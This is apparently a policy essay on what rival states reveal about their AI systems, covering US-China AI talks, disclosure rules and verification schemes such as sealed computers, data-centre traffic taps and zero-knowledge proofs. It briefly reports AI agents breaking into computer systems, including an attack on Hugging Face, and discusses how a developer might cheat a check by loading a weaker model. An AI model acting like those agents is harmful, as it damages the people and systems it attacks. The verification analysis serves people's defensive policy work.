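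That argument assumes that others know a score exists, that they can check it, and that the state loses nothing by publishing it. None of this is certain for a secret AI system. A leading state may also want to look weaker than it is.

Suppose the leader gets into the habit of withholding strong results, so that it makes an announcement with probability 0.2 whether the gap is large or small. Silence then tells the rival nothing, and its belief stays at 50%. Now suppose the leader publishes 60% of the time when the gap is small and only 10% of the time when it is large. If nothing appears, the probability of a large gap is

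(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

and silence has become a sign of strength, much as it was for Flerov. The rival has to know about the habit to draw this conclusion. If it still expects the old pattern, it will take silence as a sign of weakness and underestimate the leader.

A blanket rule against publishing reveals less than a decision to withhold one result. The American institute stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 under a general instruction, so a foreign analyst could not tell whether any particular model had alarmed officials. If the institute had withheld only its results on cyberattacks, the analyst would have had a good idea of which capability to investigate.

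### Preparing for the worst

A rival that takes the leader's silence as a sign of weakness may still prepare for the leader being far ahead. If a crash programme would take 10 units of resources and prevent a loss of 100 units if the gap is large, it is worth starting whenever the probability of a large gap is above 10%. If silence lowers the rival's estimate of that probability only to 20%, the rival starts the programme even though it thinks the leader is probably not far ahead.

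A state that does this may think it is only being careful. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. The leader then sees a crash programme and has a reason to start its own.

The missile race of the late 1950s shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can lead to a costly arms build-up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the United States would believe it was too far behind to compete. He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States began a rapid build-up. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates had been wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

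Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible account of Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. But Khrushchev's boast was false, so he could only have proved that the Soviet Union was behind. Although that would have reduced the danger for both countries, he would have given up whatever influence the bluff had brought him.

The truth probably would not have been enough either. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew how few the Soviets had. Something similar happened in the Second World War. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was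 clear that Germany would lose the war.

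## How far does the worry limit what AI institutions exchange today?

Governments and companies withhold much of what they know about the dangers of AI, and fear of informing a rival state may explain only part of this. A company that hides a testing method may only want to keep it from a commercial competitor, and a government may share nothing because it has nobody qualified to run the tests. A restriction is good evidence of the worry about rival states only if a document, an official or a participant gives that reason. Otherwise, commercial secrecy, politics or a lack of staff could explain it just as well.

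An official who cites "national security" may be worried about terrorists who want to make a pathogen rather than about rival states, and would then keep the same document secret even if China had no AI industry. The American institute's halt to publication in June 2026 is hard to classify because the reported national-security concerns could have been of either kind.

### Testing among allies

In November 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards, and the institutes gave Anthropic their findings. Anyone could read the published report, including Chinese engineers. The institutes needed the developer's permission to test this model, as they did with o1, so an omission from a published report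 may reflect a company's wishes more than a government's.

OpenAI later gave the institutes access to material the public doesn't see. The company said in September 2025 that this included unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. The public heard about the flaws only after the fix, but that is ordinary practice in computer security, so the delay need not reflect worry about foreign rivals.

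The British and American institutes both changed their names and emphasis in 2025. Britain's replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February and concentrated on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American institute became CAISI in June, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a turn away from regulation. CAISI's work includes measuring foreign AI systems, which allies can accept more easily than China can. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also listed a clear view of the international state of AI as one purpose of its agreements with companies.

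American testing has also become more secretive. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, describes agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Under these agreements, the companies may hand over models with reduced safeguards or none, staff from across the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the tests can take place in classified environments. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST.

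This secrecy may be partly aimed at rivals, but there are simpler reasons for it. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to compare its answers with facts the government classified decades ago. Companies also wouldn't hand over an unreleased model if their competitors might read about it.

The worry is also a weaker explanation because Britain's AISI kept publishing results for leading American models, with the companies' cooperation, after the American institute had stopped. The Zero Energy results, published in December, compared two OpenAI models with an older one. If officials in Washington stopped publishing mainly to prevent China from estimating the American lead, they left a very large gap, since China could still read the British results. They may have lacked the power to stop AISI from publishing, or they may have been worried about something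 else.

### The wider network

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. The network later dropped "safety" from its name, and ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* calls it the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Microsoft said in the article that it planned to share its testing priorities and methods with other countries' institutes through the network.

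Members' first joint exercise could not have revealed military secrets. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore used Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could already download, and examined its general knowledge, its invented answers and its performance in several languages. In 2025 members tested AI agents, including on cybersecurity tasks, which is closer to the work that Bucknall and colleagues considered risky for rivals to share.

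The purpose of the exercise explains the choice of Llama better than caution about leaks does, though caution would also fit. The testers wanted to find out why different institutes got different scores from the same model, so they needed a model that all of them could run. Some members also have few specialists and no agreements with the leading developers, so they couldn't contribute secrets.

China is absent from the network partly for political reasons, since the American government assembled it mostly from friendly countries. China also had no single official institute to invite in 2024. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of other countries' institutes. But the association is a coalition of existing institutions without a government laboratory like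 AISI's, so a joint test of an unreleased model would be difficult to arrange even between governments that trusted each other.

### What regulators see and the public doesn't

European and Californian rules put the reasons for secrecy in writing, so they offer better evidence than an institute's silence.

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a developer of one of the most powerful models signs the code's safety chapter, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model. The developer publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken its protections or expose sensitive commercial information, and neither ground mentions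 foreign states.

Rivalry between states affects the code through an exception to its reporting rules. Companies are supposed to give the AI Office the full report, except for anything that national-security laws require them to redact. An American company could therefore have to withhold information that the US government had classified. As more American testing moves into classified environments, this exception could start to keep information from an ally's regulator.

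The AI Act also requires officials who receive a report to protect trade secrets and "public and national security interests". They may pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU only under agreements that guarantee enough confidentiality. In principle, a British or Japanese regulator could easily obtain such an agreement, but a Chinese one would be very unlikely to.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The public can therefore see that something was removed,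 which companies working under the European code don't have to disclose.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives more. Developers report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The state exempts these reports from its public-records law, and officials have to weigh national security before passing on an incident report.

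Listing "national security" among the grounds for redaction shows that a legislature considered foreign readers, but not that the clause has kept anything from them. Trade secrets cover most of what a company would want to hide from China, and a company that could give either reason would probably choose trade secrets, because that reason doesn't require speculation about what a foreign government might do. A count of redactions by stated reason would help a great deal, and SB 53 gives companies most of what they would need to produce one.

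### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American–Chinese talks began with the narrower concern of keeping criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations at the Beijing summit in May 2026 planned a protocol of best practices to prevent this. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that its lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

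Bessent's argument is hard to reconcile with the fear of revealing who is ahead. If the American lead makes China willing to negotiate, the United States should want China to know about it. American officials advertise the lead whenever they can, but they try to protect the know-how and chips behind it.

In September, the US and China moved their AI talks into their trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, though their officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, outside the trade talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, and identifies mistrust and competition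 as the main obstacles.

The summit in Washington then led to a new Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same except that Beijing kept the term "AI" in the name. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. Neither government promises in its text to share test results, technical methods or access to models.

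Within days, President Trump said he did not want to "integrate" with China on AI (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he refused to govern the technology jointly with Xi Jinping on the grounds that it would harm American business. He had also made clear that he didn't want the United States to share its technological lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

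Only the last of these is the worry about leaks. A president who thinks joint rules would slow American companies down would reject them even if the talks revealed nothing. But his unwillingness to share the lead is the clearest evidence on the American side that the worry limits the exchange, because it is the responsible official's statement of what he won't give a rival. It sets a general boundary, but it doesn't show that American negotiators had a particular document ready and withheld it.

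### What an incident report would reveal

The channel's value depends on details the governments had not announced. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist who had proposed such channels before the Beijing summit, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

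How much a rival learns depends on the threshold for sending a notice. In an invented example, American companies record 200 incidents a year, of which ten involve Chinese computers and one of those ten does serious damage. Triolo's trigger would produce ten notices a year, and Chan's would produce one. A Chinese analyst with ten dated notices could work out roughly when American companies were testing powerful agents. But each incident would have left traces on Chinese machines, so the analyst would learn less from the ten notices than one might expect.

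A useful warning can also be short. The other government needs to know which of its systems are affected, when the trouble began, whether it has stopped, and that nobody ordered it. The last point matters most in a crisis, and a government can state it without naming the model. But the recipient might not believe this claim, and proving it would require the government to disclose more than the warning does.

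Much of what Chinese officials could learn about American incidents is already in the news. VOA mentions the attack on Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models, and a breach of an Australian health data portal that Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent. Chinese companies disclose less about such incidents, so Washington could learn more from the channel than Beijing, much as it would have learned more than Moscow from Open Skies.

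Speed may be a bigger problem than secrecy. A hotline has to work within hours, but if American officials relied on a law like California's, an ordinary incident report could reach the state 15 days after the company discovered the problem, and Beijing even later. Triolo expected the hotline to need its own technical staff, perhaps at the existing institutes, so it could fail for lack of people even if both governments were willing to share information.

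### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be more ambitious than a hotline. He also expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the new dialogue.

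The presidents met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, Bessent the next day announced a more specific understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding.

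Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, and that the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

The two leaders discussed AI in November, but it is less clear whether officials also held the promised session of the dialogue. Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions one in its report on the summit, or describes any exchange of testing practices or incident reports. Such an exchange could have happened in private, and governments often keep the content of a new channel confidential. The public record shows only a shared principle about military decisions and a promise of more.

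Trump rejected joint governance in late September, then announced joint guardrails eight weeks later. The risk that China might learn something from American safety work is unlikely to have fallen much in that time, and two days before the leaders' gathering opened, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. KJZZ points to political pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Politics seems to have changed the limits on cooperation more than any new judgement about leaks did.

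Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, offered a different explanation for the modest results in September. He said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, and that the summit's results may already be near the most the relationship allows. His explanation is consistent with the worry about leaks, but it is equally consistent with ordinary rivalry, since neither side wants to accept limits in a race it thinks it can win.

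### What Chinese officials and scholars say about exposure

Chinese leaders rarely say in public that an AI exchange might expose their country's weaknesses. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen were about safety and human control, and the commerce ministry called the September trade talks candid and constructive. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two countries that each see the other as the problem. That is a complaint about conduct, and both sides could be sincere in making it.

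The most direct evidence is a Wall Street Journal report from early 2025, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. If the report is right, China has restricted contact between specialists partly to avoid revealing its capabilities. Such a restriction would limit technical exchange more than diplomacy, because specialists can't pass on tacit knowledge without meeting.

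A Chinese official could adapt an argument for nuclear secrecy to justify withholding test results that show how far China's best unreleased models lag behind, but the case would be weaker. In a 2003 essay, Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, explained why China didn't disclose the size of its small nuclear arsenal. An enemy that doesn't know how many missiles there are can't be sure of destroying them all, so uncertainty protects the weaker side. An AI model doesn't become easier to destroy when a rival learns its score, so the official would have to argue from bargaining power or prestige instead.

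Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. A country determined to hide how advanced its AI is would have stopped them. Any secrecy must therefore concern what the companies haven't released or how the armed forces use AI.

### How much should rivals tell each other?

A RAND commentary from January 2025 takes a middle position. It describes avoiding technical matters as safer and favours subjects such as incident reporting and risk-management protocols. Officials could compare the American and Chinese frameworks for managing AI risk, discuss "red lines" (levels of capability or misbehaviour that should cause alarm), or share lessons about running a safety institute. At first they might only attend the same meetings and restate what they agree on. RAND thinks even this would be worthwhile, because specialists who know each other can cooperate faster in a crisis.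 It did not see the lack of an official Chinese institute at the time as an obstacle, since several Chinese organisations were doing similar work.

The analysts who spoke to VOA about the new channel mostly want something similar. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for building a habit of talking before an emergency.

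At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, proposed that countries' safety institutes go much further and share techniques for making AI benevolent. Each country would try the techniques on its own most capable systems and tell the others what worked, without revealing how it had made those systems so capable. He argued that governments would agree because none of them wants AI to take control from people.

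Hinton's proposal depends on whether methods for making AI well behaved are separate from methods for making it capable. RLHF made models both better behaved and more capable, while resistance to jailbreaks seems to need separate work, so some of what he wants to share would reveal a lot and some would reveal little. The proposal also requires participants to report honestly on systems that nobody else can examine.

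Bessent's plan in November to exchange practices for testing models before release falls somewhere between RAND's position and Hinton's. If the exchange covers procedures, such as who tests a model and when the company has to wait for the results, it is the kind RAND recommends. If it covers how testers get a model's best performance, it is the technical help RAND advises against. "Best practices" could mean either, so the officials who attend the meeting are left to decide what they may say.

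At the other extreme, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have banned trade in AI technology between the United States and China and barred American companies from doing AI research with Chinese partners. The ban was broad enough to cover joint safety research. Hawley said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States. That argument is about resources and know-how, so it hardly applies to a notice that an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese hospital, because the notice would give China neither.

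### What travels how far

The evidence points to a rough order in what governments and companies are willing to send abroad.

| Content | Who gets it | What best explains the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Broad principles, such as human control of major military operations | Rivals | Politics decides how firmly they commit |
| Warnings of serious incidents | Rivals, under a channel agreed but not publicly known to have carried one | No agreed threshold, few staff, and some concern about sensitive information |
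| Practices for testing models | Allies, with an exchange between rivals planned | Partly the worry about rivals, which RAND states openly |
| Access to unreleased models | The home institute, and allied institutes if the company agrees | Commercial secrecy and classification |
| Full reports on a model's risks | The regulator | Trade secrets and security, with national security as a written ground |
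| Training methods and the details of elicitation | Mostly the company that developed them | Commercial secrecy, with Trump's refusal to share the American lead as a further barrier |

The worry about rivals most clearly limits exchange of the material near the bottom of the table, but commercial secrecy would keep most of that material from being shared abroad anyway. The worry probably matters most for testing practices, because companies and allied governments already share these with each other and would have less reason to withhold them from Chinese testers if relations with China were friendly.

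Published test results don't follow this order, because they reach everyone at once. Washington and Beijing are not publicly known to have exchanged anything through their new dialogue that is nearly as detailed as AISI's reports on American models.

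## Can a state share assurance without sharing the rest?

An exchange between Washington and Beijing could be less detailed than AISI's reports. One government could tell the other only that it had tested a new AI system and that the system had stayed below an agreed danger threshold. The rival would want a reason to believe this, and the government making the claim would want to provide one without revealing its scores, its testing methods or the model itself.

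In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) sets a condition she calls demonstrable control for any check of this kind. The two sides must be able to limit what a monitoring tool collects, and the inspected side must be able to confirm that it collected nothing more. A human inspector meets this condition poorly. The host can decide where he goes and confiscate his notes, but can't fully control where he looks or find out what he remembers. A mounted camera is better because the host can fix its resolution and direction.

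The two parts of the condition can conflict. To prove that a sensor collects only what the agreement allows, its owner may have to explain how it works, which may also be secret. Vaynman therefore sees an advantage in old, familiar equipment. Of the monitoring technologies she compared, AI did worst on demonstrable control, because states keep their algorithms secret and it is hard to know what an algorithm could extract from the data.

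Daley's idea of filterability extends the condition from a single tool to a whole agreement. He wants the body that runs the agreement to state what each channel could reveal beyond the agreed claim, to test this under repeated questioning, and to limit how long it keeps the data. He cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he doesn't think success on those tasks establishes filterability for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

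A state can't filter out information that is part of the claim itself. Suppose the rival's best system scores 40 on the agreed test and the threshold is 60. When the rival hears that the other state's system is below the threshold, it learns that it is less than 20 points behind. A threshold of 90 would reveal less but also be less reassuring.

The two governments could handle the claim in five ways.

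| Design | What goes in | What the rival sees | What still leaks | Whom the rival must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | The state's own test results | "Below" or "not below" | The timing of each answer | The state making the claim |
| Delayed release | A report on the test | The report, months later | Methods, if the report describes them | The state making the claim |
| Third party | Test results or access to the model | The third party's verdict | Whatever its staff remember or pass on | The third party and its staff |
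| Sealed computer | The model, the questions and a marking program | A signed verdict | Anything hidden in the verdict, or let out by a flaw in the machine | The makers and guards of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and nothing more | The model and the test | The statement and its proof | The wording of the statement and the timing of the proof | Whoever confirms that the right model took a good test |

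### A yes or a no

AI companies already publish many claims about their models that outsiders can't check. *From Claim to Check*, an audit of 61 public claims by 12 developers, found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to what the testers had used. A rival told only "below" would have even less information for checking the claim.

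Yes-or-no answers can also reveal the exact score if the rival can keep asking questions. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 100, the rival can ask whether it is below 50, then whether it is below 25 or 75, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. Three questions narrow the score to at most 13 possibilities, and seven are always enough to find it exactly. An agreement would therefore have to fix both the threshold and the number of questions in advance.

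A harmless answer becomes revealing when a state has to repeat it. Suppose a laboratory must confirm that each major new version of its model is below the threshold before its staff may use it. The confirmations arrive on 5 January, 2 February, 2 March and 30 March. Each contains only the word "below", but the rival can tell from the dates that the laboratory finishes a version every four weeks. When the confirmation expected on 27 April doesn't arrive until 25 May, the rival suspects that a training run failed or that a version crossed the threshold. If confirmations then arrive every two weeks, the laboratory has probably obtained more chips or found a faster method.

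The laboratory could hide its schedule by reporting on the first day of every quarter and giving one answer for all its models, whether or not any are new. But then a model that crossed the threshold on 2 April might go unreported until 1 July.

Refusing to answer also reveals information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that question each other, found that accurate transcripts can together disclose a substantial amount, and that breaking off an exchange can leak information. If a laboratory misses a quarterly report, its rival learns roughly what it would have learned from a report of "not below".

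### A sealed envelope

A state could publish its full test report six months late, when the scores would be less useful to a rival. But the delay would also make the report much less useful as assurance, since the rival wants to know about the systems in use now.

The state can at least show that it didn't rewrite the report in the meantime. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. The state publishes the fingerprint on the day of the test and the report six months later, and anyone can check that the two match. If the report were just "below" or "not below", a rival could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched, so the state would add a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint.

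The fingerprint proves that the report existed on that day, but not that it was true. It is most useful to a state that expects a dispute and wants to show that it didn't invent its evidence afterwards.

### A go-between

A third party could examine the results or test the model, and give the rival only a verdict. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) collected 99 arms-control verification mechanisms in *Who Watches?*. International or other institutional bodies handled nine of the 13 used for challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects another of cheating. The sample is small and the study came out of a short online research project, but the pattern suggests that states turn to institutions when they trust each other least. For now, though, Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate on overseeing their own laboratories while they prepare for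 an international body.

An international body can also protect the secrets of a state that accuses another. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, is about international bodies that keep states' intelligence confidential. Citing their work, Vaynman explains that states hesitate to reveal that they have caught a violation because they may also reveal how they caught it and lose that advantage in a future war. If a state gives its evidence to the body in confidence, the body can investigate without publishing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. The accused state may still guess something about the source from where the inspectors ask to go.

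The state that claims to be below the threshold, by contrast, has to let the body see its own secrets. Governments supply many of an international body's staff and may use that access to spy, as the CIA did when it infiltrated the United Nations teams in Iraq. According to Vaynman, American and Soviet inspection teams also routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. But each superpower was inspecting the other, whereas Iraq had no inspectors in the United States and so got nothing in return for what it exposed.

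*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a technical body would pass everything it receives or produces to the two main rivals, the United States and China. The body couldn't filter or withhold anything from them, though its staff would face criminal penalties for leaks. Each government could check the body's conclusions for itself, so it would need to trust the body much less. But a laboratory in California would have to assume that the Chinese government would read whatever it told the inspectors. That may be acceptable in a treaty whose drafters think one missed violation could be catastrophic, but it would be a lot to disclose for a simple exchange of assurances.

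### A computer neither side can open

A sealed computer can replace the go-between. The developer loads its model, the rival loads its test, and only the verdict comes out. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of computing, points out that both sides have something to protect. Developers worry about losing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and treat even the file's size as sensitive. Testers may not want developers to see the marking criteria.

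The usual version relies on a special processor that keeps its memory encrypted, even from the computer's owner. Before anyone loads a secret, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program it is about to run and signs it with a key built into the chip. Both sides compare this fingerprint with that of a program they have already inspected. If the two match, they send in the encrypted model and test, and the program returns a signed result.

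Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar device called an information barrier. It sits between a radiation detector and the inspector and removes information about the weapon's design, so that in the simplest version the inspector sees only a green or red light. The host has to be sure the device isn't recording the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged the light.

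*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) tested sealed checking on a small scale. An AI auditor inside a sealed environment reads a private collection of computer code and gives an outsider signed answers to questions about it, without revealing the code itself. A cap on the number of questions and a mathematical limit on leakage are meant to stop the outsider from reconstructing the code bit by bit. When the researchers included code that didn't do what it should, the auditor correctly told it apart from compliant code. But one version of the system sends some of the material to a commercial AI company for analysis, which no government would allow with a secret model.

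*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related system, in which a sealed AI model works on confidential data from several parties. The researchers trained the model not to repeat sensitive inputs and added a monitor that rewords any output that reveals them. They report negligible leakage and a drop in the model's usefulness of less than six percentage points. However, they count a leak only when sensitive inputs appear in the output, word for word or paraphrased. A foreign intelligence service would also try to draw inferences from outputs that contained none of those inputs.

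The owner of the secrets might want to check each output before it is released. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues that people who entrust data to a sealed AI service should be able to inspect every disclosure, because even tightly controlled outputs can reveal more than intended. This is very close to filterability. But a state that could block a suspicious output could also block an unfavorable verdict. The agreement would therefore have to specify the form of the verdict so tightly that the state could object only to the answer.

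Both governments would also have to trust the processor. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. Chinese officials would have another reason to refuse an American chip, because they could suspect it of containing hidden controls, as Pakistan suspected a kill switch in American locks for nuclear weapons.

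One alternative is to use a secured data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one with strict limits on how much information can leave and on-site staff who have little contact with the outside. It estimates that this could take one to six years to develop. The limit on outgoing data would protect large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and a million bits a day can leave the building. A thief would need about 22,000 years to smuggle out the weights, but a description of a useful training trick might fit into 200 characters, or about 1,600 bits, and could be smuggled out in a couple of minutes.

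### Is it the right model?

A developer could load a weaker model into the sealed computer and keep the dangerous one elsewhere. To catch this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The taps would record only fingerprints of the traffic. An auditor could then select some fingerprints and require the operator to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would repeat the computation. If the declared model didn't reproduce the recorded output, the auditor would know that the operator had run something else.

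Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips do many low-precision calculations at once, and the last digits can vary from one run to the next. A cheat could blame any discrepancy on this noise or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that if the operator records some extra information with each output, the checker can reproduce the output to the last bit, so the result is a simple pass or fail. The checker needs the model's weights and full details of the hardware and software, so these have to go into the sealed facility too.

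The taps would also miss any data centre the inspectors didn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a similar system, leaves hidden data centres out of scope and describes the solutions as more political than technical. That omission is serious if the purpose is to reassure a rival that no dangerous model exists, but it matters less if the claim is only about one named model, which the rival can already see in use.

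### Proving a match without showing the object

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof offers the most protection, because the rival learns only that a statement is true. For example, a government that agrees to dismantle a warhead has to show inspectors that it is real and not a dummy, without revealing how it is built.

Suppose that a genuine warhead sends 30, 70 and 50 particles to three detectors. The pattern would say something about its shape, so the host keeps it secret. Before the measurement, and out of the inspector's sight, the host sets the three counters to 70, 30 and 50. A genuine warhead then brings every counter to 100, and the inspector sees three identical totals whatever the design. A dummy that sends 45 particles to the first detector brings that counter to 115. (Real counts also vary by chance, which this example ignores.)

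The host could try to cheat by setting the counters to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of counters, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on a reference warhead known to be genuine and which to use on the warhead under test. If the host has rigged one set, it escapes detection half the time. Over ten rounds, its chance of escaping every time is 1 in 1,024. The inspector still needs another way to know that the reference warhead is genuine.

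Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, showed that equipment of this general kind can work. They built an imaging system that uses a zero-knowledge protocol to protect an object's geometry, and demonstrated both a correct match and a correct rejection. They also developed procedures to give inspectors more confidence in the result. The system was demonstrated for use in future treaties, so it hasn't been tested against a government determined to cheat.

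*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way to track warheads without intrusive inspections. Each state would make encrypted records of its warheads that it couldn't later change, then prove that the records satisfied the treaty's limits without revealing sensitive details. The proof covers only the records, so on its own it can't expose an unrecorded warhead.

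### The same proof for an AI model

For AI, a state would publish a fingerprint of its model's weights and then prove that a model with that fingerprint scored below the threshold. Such proofs currently take too long to compute for lengthy tests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. A model attacking a simulated network might need 10,000 queries. At 300 seconds each, one after another, the proof would take about 35 days, and it would take longer for the most capable models, which are much larger.

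Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation. The developer commits to a record of every step of the computation, which it can't change later, and the checker asks to see a few entries along randomly chosen paths through it. A developer that used a different model would probably get caught. But the entries reveal something about the model, so the method is no longer zero-knowledge, and a state would again have to decide how much it could safely show.

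Question-and-answer tests are a more realistic start. *P⁴Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs to test language models on mathematics. Organisers often keep such questions secret to stop developers training on them, so everyone must trust the organiser to write good questions, mark the answers and report the scores honestly. With a proof, outsiders can check the result themselves. Mathematics suits this method because a program can mark the answers.

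Even a perfect proof can reveal secrets through the statement it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one possible system fits the public description, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct the system. A state should therefore prove its claim about "a model", without including the model's size or how it was trained in the statement. The time needed to produce the proof can also leak information, because it can depend on the secret.

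Tests that need a human expert or a laboratory are even harder. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general when the answer depends on such an outside source. The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a secret molecule and is labelled with its structure. Each column stands for a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passes. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test.

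With ten tests and 1,024 molecules, each molecule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so there is about a 37% chance that none does. A cheat can pick a molecule at random and give the proof an honest person would give if that molecule had passed. A checker who never asks the laboratory about that molecule sees what it would see from an honest prover, so it accepts the false claim. The checker can avoid being fooled only by asking about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure, and the structure is the secret.

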